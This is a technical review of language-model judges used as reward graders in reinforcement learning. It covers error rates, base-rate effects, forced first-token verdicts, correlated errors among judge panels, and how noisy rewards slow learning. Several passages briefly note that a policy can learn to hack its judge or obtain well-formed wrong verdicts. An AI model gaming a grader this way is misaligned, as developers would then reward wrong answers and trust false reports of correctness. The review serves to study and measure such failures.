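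The closest evidence on how much difference such instructions make comes from *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), which tested 16 small judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, on answers to mathematics, science and common-sense questions. The judges had the reference answer, and a program produced the gold label. Laddha and colleagues also told some judges to be strict, or to be lenient by giving partial credit and forgiving errors.

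| Judge | Reply | No added instruction | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Up to 10 tokens | 86.8% | 86.7% | 76.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | With reasoning | 83.7% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | Up to 10 tokens | 88.2% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | With reasoning | 87.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Up to 10 tokens | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | With reasoning | 87.9% | 87.8% | 88.0% |

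The figures are accuracies. The strict instruction never helped these three judges, and it lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 12 points when the judge reasoned first. According to Laddha and colleagues, it led the judge to second-guess correct answers. The lenient instruction made LLaMA-3.1-8B accept wrong answers, while neither instruction had much effect on Qwen3-14B. The strict instruction was general, and a specific rule about ambiguous answers might do less harm. A developer who adds such a rule to a small judge should still check how many correct answers the judge now rejects.

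### Readable and wrong

A judge can give a readable verdict every time and still agree poorly with human graders. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 judges with human graders on 500 answers. The smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, always gave a readable verdict, but its kappa with the humans was only 0.10, little better than chance agreement. The other 14 had kappas between 0.70 and 0.91 and gave readable verdicts at least 99.8% of the time, so the rate of readable verdicts was almost no help in choosing a judge.

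Laddha and colleagues found a similar case in LLaMA-3.2-1B. When limited to ten tokens per reply, the model gave a readable verdict 94% of the time and a correct one 43% of the time. Only 46% of the readable verdicts were correct, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

A schema does not make verdicts repeatable. Ayyagari ran each of four judges ten times on identical inputs, with the schema in place and the temperature at 0. Two runs disagreed between 0.13% and nearly 10% of the time, depending on the judge. The judges were comparing two answers, often of similar quality, and a judge given a reference answer may be more consistent. But a temperature of 0 evidently does not guarantee identical verdicts on a commercial service. A strict format also cannot stop a policy from learning to obtain well-formed verdicts that are wrong.

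### Forcing the first token

The strictest format doesn't let the judge write anything. The program gives the judge the prompt, compares the probabilities of the labels as the first token of its reply, and picks the more likely label. Constrained decoding gives much the same result if the schema allows only a label. This takes little compute and always produces a readable verdict, but the judge might otherwise have written something else, such as "Let me compare the two".

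Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured how often this happens. They showed five open-weight judges, each with at most 8 billion parameters, two responses to the same instruction and asked them to name the better one with a single character. They presented each pair in both orders. The judge would have started its reply with a label in both orders on 51% to 100% of pairs, depending on the judge, the labels and the test set.

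On the other 924 pairs, the judge had no settled view, and the verdict forced from its first token mostly reflected the order of the responses. In 829 of them (90%), the forced verdict changed to the other response when Villuri and colleagues swapped the two, and in 827 of those it favored whichever response came first. When the judge could write before deciding, its verdict changed on 47% of the pairs, which is still high.

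Forcing a verdict reduced accuracy surprisingly little. The accuracy of forced and written verdicts differed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions, and by 6.7 points at most. Villuri and colleagues explain that the judges were already close to guessing on these pairs, so letting them write mainly replaced one kind of guess with another.

The result carries over only in part to a judge that grades a single answer against a reference, because there is no first or second response to favour. An undecided judge might instead lean towards one of the labels, though Villuri and colleagues did not test this. When the judge was unsure, a lean towards YES would make the forced reading accept wrong answers, and a lean towards NO would make it reject correct ones. As with pairs, a forced label may also differ from the judge's conclusion, even when the judge would have chosen to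 begin with that label. On up to 5.5% of the pairs where a judge chose to begin with a label, it went on to argue for the other response.

Before training, a developer can check for the problem by measuring how often the judge's most probable first token is one of the verdict labels. This check needs no gold labels and almost no compute, but it has to use the developer's own prompt and questions. With one judge and one test set, Villuri and colleagues raised the rate from 51% to 68% just by changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2. A judge like Su and colleagues' 7B model should do well on this check because it was trained to predict the verdict directly.

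### Deciding at once or after reasoning

Su and colleagues asked for no reasoning because they were unsure that a judge needs it to decide whether two final answers mean the same thing. They left the question open. Laddha and colleagues tested it by giving 13 of their judges either ten tokens for a verdict or up to 8,192 tokens in which to reason first. (Their other three judges always reason, and would have used up the ten tokens before reaching a verdict. Many newer models have the same problem with a short limit.)

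Neither approach won overall. On mathematics, eight of the 13 judges were more accurate when they answered at once. On common-sense questions, eight were more accurate after reasoning. The swings for a single judge could be large. Qwen3-4B went from 71% to 95% with reasoning on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, while Qwen2.5-3B fell from 91% to 80% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The averages over all eight test sets hide much of this:

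| Judge | Readable, 10 tokens | Accuracy, 10 tokens | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 94.0% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0% | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100.0% | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 100.0% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

Laddha and colleagues suggest that mathematical answers need little deliberation because the judge only has to match a number or an expression. A judge with room to reason may also be more likely to grade against its own solution instead of the reference. But the prompt for quick verdicts also told the judge to look only at the final answer, which may account for some of their advantage in mathematics.

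The gold labels may also be unreliable. After reasoning, six of the strongest judges all scored between 79.2% and 79.8% on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense that the task demands, but a likelier cause is that the program that produced the gold labels misread many of the answers. The judges had the right answer in front of them, and six judges making their own mistakes would be unlikely to score so close together. Wrong labels would lower all the scores on that test, so the low scores would be little evidence of whether reasoning helps.

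Another comparison mostly favors letting judges explain their verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured whether a judge's verdicts were consistent with one another, which is necessary for accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. Judges that had to give a verdict without an explanation were generally less consistent on the easier of two question sets. On the harder set, weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed level or improved slightly.

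Neither study covers medical answers. Matching "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction" is about as simple as matching two numbers, so a quick verdict is probably enough. Deciding whether "long-standing atrial fibrillation" satisfies "chronic supraventricular tachycardia" takes a step or two of medical reasoning, so a judge might do better if it can write those steps down.

The main argument for quick verdicts is that they save compute. Laddha and colleagues put the reduction in output at nearly 800-fold, but this figure compares token limits of 10 and 8,192, and judges seldom use the whole allowance. According to Ayyagari, an explanation comparing two answers is usually a few hundred tokens long. If it is 300 tokens, a ten-token reply reduces output 30-fold, and the overall saving is smaller because reading the prompt takes about the same compute either way. The saving still matters at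 the scale of training. A run with eight million verdicts, the most that Aggarwal and colleagues' setup could require, would need 2.4 billion tokens of explanation at that length.

### Rewards from the judge's confidence

A one-word verdict discards the judge's confidence. The reward is 1 whether the judge gave YES a probability of 0.99 or 0.51. Su and colleagues also tried using the probability itself as the reward. If the judge outputs YES, the reward is the probability of YES, and if it outputs NO, the reward is 1 minus the probability of NO. A YES at 0.6 then gives a reward of 0.6 and a NO at 0.6 gives 0.4, instead of the binary rewards of 1 and 0. An output that is neither label still gives a reward of 0.

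In Su and colleagues' equations, the judge samples its verdict from its probabilities of YES and NO. An answer with a 60% chance of a YES therefore earns a binary reward of 0.6 on average, while the probability-based reward is 0.6 every time. The probability-based reward can be seen as the binary reward without the randomness of sampling, so it should help where the judge is often unsure.

The results fit that expectation only loosely. On mathematics, where Su and colleagues think that the judge was nearly always confident, the two rewards came within a point of each other in every setting. On the multi-subject questions, the policies scored as follows:

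| Training algorithm | Judge | Binary reward | Probability-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 7B | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| REINFORCE | 72B | 26.6% | 30.3% |
| RLOO | 7B | 28.1% | 30.0% |
| RLOO | 72B | 28.4% | 30.6% |
| REINFORCE++ | 7B | 29.1% | 29.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 72B | 30.3% | 28.8% |

Su and colleagues highlight the first row, a gain of 3.9 points, but in the last row the binary reward is ahead by 1.5. Which reward does better seems to depend more on the training algorithm than on the judge, though with one run per cell that could be chance. Su and colleagues present the probability-based reward as one of their main innovations, but they used the binary reward for their longest runs, with up to 100,000 samples.

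The probability-based reward also works poorly with GRPO. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong, and the judge gives YES a probability of 0.001 for seven of them and 0.02 for the eighth. With binary rewards, all eight would almost certainly get 0 and have no effect. With probability-based rewards, GRPO rescales the differences within the group, so the eighth answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get with binary rewards. Su and colleagues' batch-wide normalization mostly avoids this, because a difference of 0.019 stays small compared with the variation across the whole batch.

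The method also needs a judge that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. If the judge has just written two paragraphs concluding that the answers match, the probability of YES will be close to 1, no matter how doubtful the case was at the start.

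## How often judges err, and in which direction

The simplest measure of a judge is its *accuracy*, the share of its verdicts that match the gold labels (the verdicts treated as correct, usually from experts or an exact check). Accuracy also depends on the answers being judged. If a policy gets only 10% of its questions right, a judge that rejects everything is 90% accurate, even though a policy trained on its verdicts would learn nothing.

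### One judge, three sets of answers

The false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) avoid this problem because the FPR is measured only on incorrect answers and the FNR only on correct ones. The judge that rejects everything has an FPR of 0% and an FNR of 100%, so its Youden's index is 0. Many papers replace the FNR with *recall*, which is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, or 1 − FNR.

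A developer also needs to know how many of the rewards are deserved. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct. It depends on both error rates and on the *base rate*, the share of all answers that are correct:

precision = base rate × (1 − FNR) / [base rate × (1 − FNR) + (1 − base rate) × FPR]

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones. If it grades 1,000 answers, of which 100 are correct, it accepts 95 of the correct answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 32% of its 140 rewards go to wrong answers. If half of the answers are correct, only 5% of its rewards go to wrong answers.

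*Cohen's kappa* also moves with the base rate:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, 10% of the answers are correct according to the gold labels, and the judge accepts 14%. Two graders who accepted those shares at random would agree on 78.8% of the answers, so the judge's kappa is (0.95 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788), or 0.76. If half of the answers were correct, the same judge would have a kappa of 0.90.

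| Measure | 10% of answers correct | 50% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Youden's index | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Share of rewards that go to wrong answers | 32% | 5% | 0.6% |

Kappa also can't distinguish a judge that accepts too much from one that rejects too much, because its value stays the same if the judge's labels and the gold labels are swapped.

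*From Accuracy to Robustness* shows the effect of the base rate in real data. Qwen2.5-7B judged answers to problems from Skywork-OR1, a collection of difficult mathematics questions. Its precision was 98% over all the answers, but 64% on those that a rule-based checker had already rejected. Random guessing had a precision of 18% on the rejected answers, so only about 18% of them were correct. The judge accepted 34% of the correct ones, a low recall explained by the rejected answers also being harder to grade. These figures imply an FPR of roughly 4%. Even at that low rate, more than a third of the rejected answers that the judge accepted were wrong. Some developers run a judge only on answers that a rule has rejected, so the precision on those answers is the one that matters to them.

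### Which way graders lean

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On four sets of mathematics problems, the three checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness* had a precision of at least 0.99. Their average recall across the four sets was between 0.86 and 0.93, and the lowest recall for any checker on a single set was 0.78. GPT-4o supplied the gold labels, and its kappa with two human graders on a sample of 1,000 was 0.93.

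*TinyV* (2025), which also studied a rule-based checker, reports that more than 38% of a model's responses "suffer from false negatives". According to Gupta and Joshi, this is the share of 226,000 *rejected* answers that were correct. An FNR is instead calculated as a share of all correct answers. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, the reported figure is consistent with an FNR of 9% when the checker rejects a fifth of all answers, and 78% when it rejects nine tenths of them.

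Judges seem to lean the other way. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, studied both kinds of grader on mathematics. As Gupta and Joshi report their results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model judge had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite two further signs of leniency. When judges disagreed about an answer, the answer was usually wrong, so the judge that accepted it had made the mistake. And a weak judge that marked individual criteria in a rubric had 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives in medicine, and 19.8% and 4.4% in science. (The gold labels in that study came from a panel of stronger models.)

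A likely reason for the difference is that a judge compares meanings instead of characters, so it must decide which mismatches to ignore and sometimes ignores one that matters.

But a learned grader can also lean heavily towards rejection. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, measured three reward models after converting their continuous scores into accept or reject with a cutoff. On school mathematics problems, AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The other two accepted far more wrong answers:

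| Grader | Test | FPR | FNR | Youden's index | Rewards to wrong answers if 10% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker (Cai and colleagues) | Mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 0% |
| Language model judge (Cai and colleagues) | Mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 78% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 23% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | 74% |
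| RM-Mistral-7B | Code | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 | 86% |

The last two columns are calculated from the error rates. The judge and AceMath-7B-RM have fairly similar Youden's indices, but if 10% of the policy's answers were correct, most of the judge's rewards would go to wrong answers and most of AceMath-7B-RM's to correct ones. Which of the two is more accurate also depends on how many of the policy's answers are correct. At 10%, AceMath-7B-RM would be 94% accurate and the judge 68%. At 90%, the judge would be 82% accurate and AceMath-7B-RM 65%.

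AceMath's 2.0% is probably too favourable. El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones, which leaves solutions that contradict themselves. A policy's own mistakes usually follow from its reasoning, so they should be harder to spot. The direction of the errors depends partly on the cutoff, because a higher cutoff rejects more answers, both correct and wrong. Developers can make a yes-or-no judge stricter in the same way by giving the reward only when its probability of YES is at least, say, 0.9.

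Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a program or a model. Tests for code are programs, but they often accept wrong answers because they cover only some possible inputs. A grader's settings also affect how often it errs. In one audit they cite, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten reference answers, all mathematically identical to the originals.

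### How accurate a judge has to be

*VerifyBench* (2025) tests graders that compare an answer with a reference. It covers numbers, expressions, multiple-choice answers and short text, and has a harder companion set, VerifyBench-Hard. According to Gupta and Joshi, general language models lost about 20 points of accuracy on the harder set, while the best systems lost about 8. Most of the difference between good and mediocre judges therefore shows up only on difficult cases. The benchmark first appeared in May 2025, so current models may well lose less.

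*VerifyBench* also reports that training with judges of 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse, while training with judges of 92% or more improved it. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment, too, the less accurate judge ruined the policy and the more accurate one improved it. Neither result gives a general threshold, because the test sets differ in their mix of correct and wrong answers and in their share of hard cases. A judge that scores 90% on one set might score 80% or 97% on another. A good score also does not predict whether a policy will learn to hack the judge.

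Laddha and colleagues found that judges' accuracy varied widely by task. Their best small judge had an overall accuracy of 89.55%, but the top judges scored 92% to 97% on mathematics and 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a common-sense test whose gold labels look doubtful. The overall figure would therefore mislead a developer training on either mathematics or common-sense questions.

### Harder questions and stronger policies

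A judge's error rate also depends on the question and on how capable the policy is. For *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged answers from all 15 without a reference answer. Where possible, the judges received equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by how often the 15 models got it right.

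The judges rejected a larger share of correct answers on harder questions. Gupta and Joshi report an FNR of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of the questions and 0.6% on the easiest. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the judges caught. That depended on which model wrote the answer, because stronger models made mistakes that were harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi also report that as the answering model improved, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepted (its FPR) rose from 32% to 83%.

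A policy becomes a stronger answering model during training, so its judge could get worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones even if the judge itself doesn't change. This would be hard to see from the rewards. Suppose the policy's accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, the judge's FPR rises from 32% to 83%, and the share of correct answers the judge accepts rises from 80% to 90%. The share of rewards that go to wrong answers falls from 62% to 19% because there are fewer wrong answers, but Youden's index falls from 0.48 to 0.07. The judge now accepts nearly everything, so it can hardly teach the policy to correct its remaining mistakes.

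This drift is probably much weaker for a judge with a reference answer. A judge without one would likely make the same mistakes as a strong model. Gupta and Joshi treat it as a hypothesis that such judges deteriorate in the same way.

There is some evidence of a different drift in graders that use references. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, one rule-based checker accepted a smaller share of the correct answers from stronger models. Its recall averaged 0.92 for the two models trained for long reasoning. Stronger models solve problems that weaker ones can't, and the answers to those problems tend to be complicated expressions that a rule fails to match. A judge might also reject correct medical answers that are long, which a better policy would write more often.

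Replacing the judge with a stronger model doesn't always help. Zhou and colleagues found that judges that were better at solving problems were usually better at judging answers to them, most clearly on questions of medium difficulty. On very easy or very hard questions, or when the model answering them was strong, GPT-4o sometimes had no advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

### Leniency, self-preference and length

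Leniency is the easiest bias to measure in correctness grading because it shows up as an FPR above the FNR. It varies a lot between judges. When Ayyagari had four judges rate single answers from 1 to 10, the scores differed by about two points depending on the judge. Those ratings measured overall quality, but a judge that gives higher ratings may also be more likely to accept borderline diagnoses.

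*Self-preference* means that a judge favours text from its own model or model family. The closest measurement in correctness grading comes from *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), in which a model checked its own answers to olympiad-level problems from OlympiadBench. It rejected only 9% to 13% of its wrong answers, a false positive rate of at least 87%, but its rejections were nearly always correct. For comparison, simple tests for code caught 82% to 91% of the wrong programs.

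This may reflect repeated mistakes rather than favouritism. A model that misunderstands a problem while solving it is likely to misunderstand it again while checking, and would accept the same mistake from any other model. Separating the two explanations would require comparing a judge's FPR on its own wrong answers with its FPR on similar wrong answers from other models. Zhou and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found checking across model families particularly effective, which fits either explanation. Under either one, a developer who uses the policy's own model as the judge, as NVIDIA's toolkit allows, should expect more false positives than with a judge from another family. Giving the judge a reference answer should reduce the problem, because the judge no longer has to rely on its own solution.

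Ayyagari lists studies from 2023 and 2024 in which judges favoured longer answers, but those judges rated answers or compared two of them rather than grading correctness. Gupta and Joshi's survey gives no rate for this bias in correctness grading. The bias can affect grades less when the judge receives only a short final answer, as in Su and colleagues' method, than when it receives a full response, as in Chen and colleagues'. A developer can easily test for it by comparing the FPR on short wrong answers with the FPR on long ones.

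### The same judge, asked again

When a judge at a temperature of 0 changes its verdict between runs, it does so mostly on a small group of answers. Ayyagari ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on one benchmark, and repeated verdicts differed 4.9% of the time overall. On the items where the verdict ever changed, they differed about 40% of the time, which is not far from random. Those items therefore made up roughly 12% of the benchmark.

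Biskupski and Kleber tested yes-or-no verdicts instead of comparisons. They repeated the verdicts five times with 12 models and three prompts, and agreement between runs was never below 95.54%. Smaller models were, if anything, more consistent than large ones. Most of the 534 test items concerned harmful content and only a small set concerned factual correctness, so the result is only weak evidence about medical answers.

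Repeated runs can't be used to find the mistakes that a judge makes every time. If it always wrongly rejects "acute rhinosinusitis" when the reference is "common cold", it is perfectly consistent on that answer. The variation between runs is still worth measuring because it shows which answers are borderline for the judge, which are the best ones to give to an expert.

### Nine judges, about two votes

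If judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote among several would be far more reliable than any one of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority label counted as correct.

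Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between every pair of judges. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

effective votes = number of judges / [1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation]

For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges hardly helps, because at this correlation the result cannot exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

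The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, a panel with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

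Many of the items were ambiguous, which may explain some of the correlation between judges but can't explain all of it. Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, and if nine judges all reject a label that only 45 of 100 people chose, it is harsh to call that a shared mistake. However, the same measure gave 5.79 effective votes for human annotators. The judges also had only about two effective votes on RewardBench, where they chose the better of two answers.

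Nobody seems to have measured how strongly errors correlate among judges that compare an answer with a reference. The correlation could be just as high when the errors come from a shared gap in knowledge, such as not knowing an obscure synonym for a disease. Laddha and colleagues did test votes among three small judges that had references, and the best panel was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge. Kohli's result also weakens checks that compare a judge with another model, such as Su and colleagues' comparison of their evaluator with GPT-4o.

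Errors can also cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of rule-based checkers in which errors on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, although part of this may reflect how hard each question was. By the same formula, those eight verdicts carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Grading a few answers to each of many questions therefore gives a better estimate of a judge's error rate than grading the same number of answers to fewer questions.

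### What a report on a judge should state

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting standard for studies that train with an automatic grader. Its central item is the FPR and FNR, or Youden's index with a margin of error, measured on the policy's own answers at the start and the end of training. Rates from a public benchmark are a poor substitute, since they describe answers from other models, and rates from the start alone would miss the kind of drift that Zhou and colleagues found. The other items that concern the judge are

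- its name and version, how the program extracts the answer, and how long the judge's reply may be,
- whether its errors are random or follow a pattern, with false positives and false negatives tested separately,
- how it responds to answers designed to fool it,
- the share of unreadable verdicts,
- which grader evaluated the final policy, if it was a different one.

The share of correct answers belongs on this list too, because readers need it to calculate precision from the error rates. Ayyagari recommends at least five repeated runs per judge and a margin of error for the share of verdicts that change. Ayyagari meant this advice for leaderboards, but judging a few hundred answers five times would take very little compute compared with a training run.

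The FNR is hard to measure when correct answers are rare. In the earlier example, where the judge is right 95% of the time and 10% of the answers are correct, the judge rejects 860 of 1,000 answers, and only 5 of those are correct. An expert who checks 200 rejected answers will find one correct answer on average. About 31% of the time the expert will find none and conclude that the FNR is zero, while an expert who finds three will estimate it at 12%. El Mansouri and colleagues avoided this problem by building a balanced test set of 747 correct and 747 wrong answers, but they had to invent the wrong ones. A more realistic method is to have experts label the policy's answers before anyone looks at the verdicts, and to continue until there are enough of both kinds.

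El Mansouri and colleagues also calculate that, with 747 answers of each kind, the estimate of Youden's index is within 0.108 of the true value with 95% confidence. This margin is wide because it has to hold for any grader. For AceMath-7B-RM, an ordinary margin of error would be about 0.036, if errors on different answers are independent.

A report should also state who supplied the gold labels. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 16.4% of the answers that researchers had selected as wrong were actually correct, because the reference was incomplete or the comparison program had failed. Measured against those labels, a perfect judge would appear to have an FPR of 16.4%. GPT-4o agreed with people closely enough to replace them as the source of labels in mathematics, but medical labels have to come from clinicians, who do not always agree with one another.

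## How random grading errors affect learning

A policy can learn from a judge that accepts a third of all wrong answers if the judge's errors are random, because correct answers still receive the reward more often than wrong ones. The difference between the two probabilities of reward is Youden's index, J, which largely determines how fast the policy learns.

### How much of the signal survives

Take the judge that Cai and colleagues measured, with its FPR of 33.6% and FNR of 16.2%. A wrong answer earned 0.336 on average, and a correct one earned 1 − 0.162 = 0.838. If the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both cases:

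expected reward = FPR + J × true reward

The sum is FPR for a wrong answer and FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR), which simplifies to 1 − FNR, for a correct one. J is about 0.50 for this judge.

The FPR in this formula is a bonus that every answer gets, right or wrong, and GRPO removes it by comparing answers with one another. If a share *p* of the group is correct, the average reward is FPR + J × *p*, and subtracting it gives

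expected reward − group average = J × (true reward − *p*)

If a quarter of the answers are correct, a perfect judge would score a correct answer 0.75 above the average and a wrong one 0.25 below it. With this judge, the distances are 0.38 and 0.13, so training pushes the model in the same direction but half as strongly.

Training favors correct answers even when most rewards go to wrong ones. In a group with two correct answers and six wrong ones, the judge would accept 1.7 correct answers and 2.0 wrong ones on average. But each correct answer is two and a half times as likely to be rewarded as each wrong one, and over many groups that difference adds up.

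The analysis above assumes that the FPR and FNR are the same for every question and answer. An average J of 0.5 can also come from a judge that grades three quarters of the questions perfectly and has an incorrect reference answer for each of the rest. If the policy's wrong answers in that last quarter all match the incorrect references, the judge accepts every wrong answer and rejects every correct one, so J is −1 there. Longer training would then make the policy better on most questions and worse on the others.

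### Why hard questions lose the most

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which the judge's errors change. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the signal then shrinks by J multiplied by the ratio of the true standard deviation to the observed one. For Cai and colleagues' judge and a large group, the average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers would be:

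| Share of answers correct | Gap, perfect judge | Gap, this judge | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 1.05 | 23% |
| 25% | 2.31 | 1.01 | 44% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 75% | 2.31 | 1.11 | 48% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 1.29 | 28% |

With a perfect judge, GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard question. If the judge accepts a third of wrong answers, rewards vary on every question, so GRPO no longer gives the rare success extra weight. The effect is smaller in groups of eight, where the advantage cannot exceed 2.65 even with a perfect judge. This matters for medical training sets such as the one from Chen and colleagues, who deliberately removed easy questions.

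### Learning, drifting and unlearning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled how such a signal affects a whole training run. They treat the policy's answers to one question as a choice among a few ways of reasoning, some right and some wrong, and calculate how GRPO shifts probability between them. If J is above zero, the wrong ways of reasoning gradually die out. If J is zero, the policy only drifts by chance. If J is below zero, the wrong ways take over.

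The paper's boldest prediction is that random errors change how fast the policy learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches. With J at 0.5, training should need roughly twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy as with a perfect grader. The prediction doesn't apply to questions the policy never answers correctly, because even a perfect grader would have no correct answers to reward.

Rad and colleagues tested the effect of random grading errors by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. Unit tests graded each program as correct or incorrect, and the researchers flipped the results at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps and tested the model on 594 other problems without flipping the results. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of these test problems.

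| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J had the predicted effect, and a grader only slightly worse than chance almost completely destroyed the policy. The runs were too short to show whether policies trained with noisy graders would eventually have caught up. For a developer with a fixed budget, slower learning means lower accuracy. With J at 0.7, the policy made about three quarters of the possible gain.

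The two rows with J at 0.3 show that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their prediction for the late stages of training, but that prediction implies the opposite order, because errors die out faster when there are no false negatives. The standard deviation of the rewards gives a better explanation. When the policy gets a question right 12.8% of the time and answers are graded in groups of eight, the average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers is 0.75 with the false negatives and 0.60 with the false positives. (A perfect grader would give 2.26.) The order reverses once the policy gets more than half of its answers right. False positives are therefore more harmful for a weak policy or hard questions, but perhaps not for a strong policy. The measured difference is also small, at 1.4 points, or about eight problems out of 594.

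### When more training doesn't close the gap

The prediction that random errors change only the speed of learning holds when training has no penalty for drifting from the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with such a penalty, random errors lower the policy's final accuracy, though it still ends above where it started. The errors weaken the reward signal but not the penalty, so the two balance closer to the starting model. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

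The loss in accuracy depends on the strength of the penalty. According to El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, a policy that starts at 25% accuracy with a penalty weight of 1 would end at 81% with a perfect judge and at 48% with Cai and colleagues' judge. With a weight of 0.1, both would end above 99.9%. So when the penalty is weak, the judge's errors should hardly affect final accuracy, although few real runs last long enough to get close to it.

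*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* directly tests the effect of random grading errors on two small Qwen2.5 models, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers added false positives and false negatives to the grading, then increased the number of answers per question. The accuracy gap between training with and without these errors persisted despite much more compute. Extra answers average out some of the randomness in each update, but they don't add training steps, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap more.

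### Four ways to flip a reward

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) varied both how often verdicts were wrong and which verdicts were wrong together. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, sampling 16 programs per problem and rewarding each program by the share of the problem's three unit tests it passed. They flipped test results at a set rate, so the false positive and false negative rates were equal and Youden's J was 1 minus twice the flip rate.

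The main experiment flipped either all the results in a group or none of them, with a new random draw each time a problem came up. The reported score is the policy's average at two fixed points late in training, on 90 other problems with exact tests. It was 0.890 without errors and between 0.882 and 0.885 with 5% to 20% of groups flipped. It fell to 0.870 at 30% and 0.806 at 40%.

The averages at error rates up to 20% are all within one point of the clean run, but the true losses could be larger. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. This interval covers only the variation between training runs. The test has only 90 problems, so the choice of problems adds more uncertainty.

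Flipping a whole group is also an unusually mild error. It reverses every advantage exactly and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. If 20% of groups are flipped, a problem pushes the policy the right way four times out of five and the wrong way once, which leaves 60% of the signal. Errors on single answers are more disruptive because they change which answers in a group look best. Plesner and colleagues compared four structures at a rate of 10%:

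| What each error flips | Qwen3 8B, final score | GLM4 9B, final score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (exact tests) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for every program in the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| A single result | 0.852 | 0.864 |

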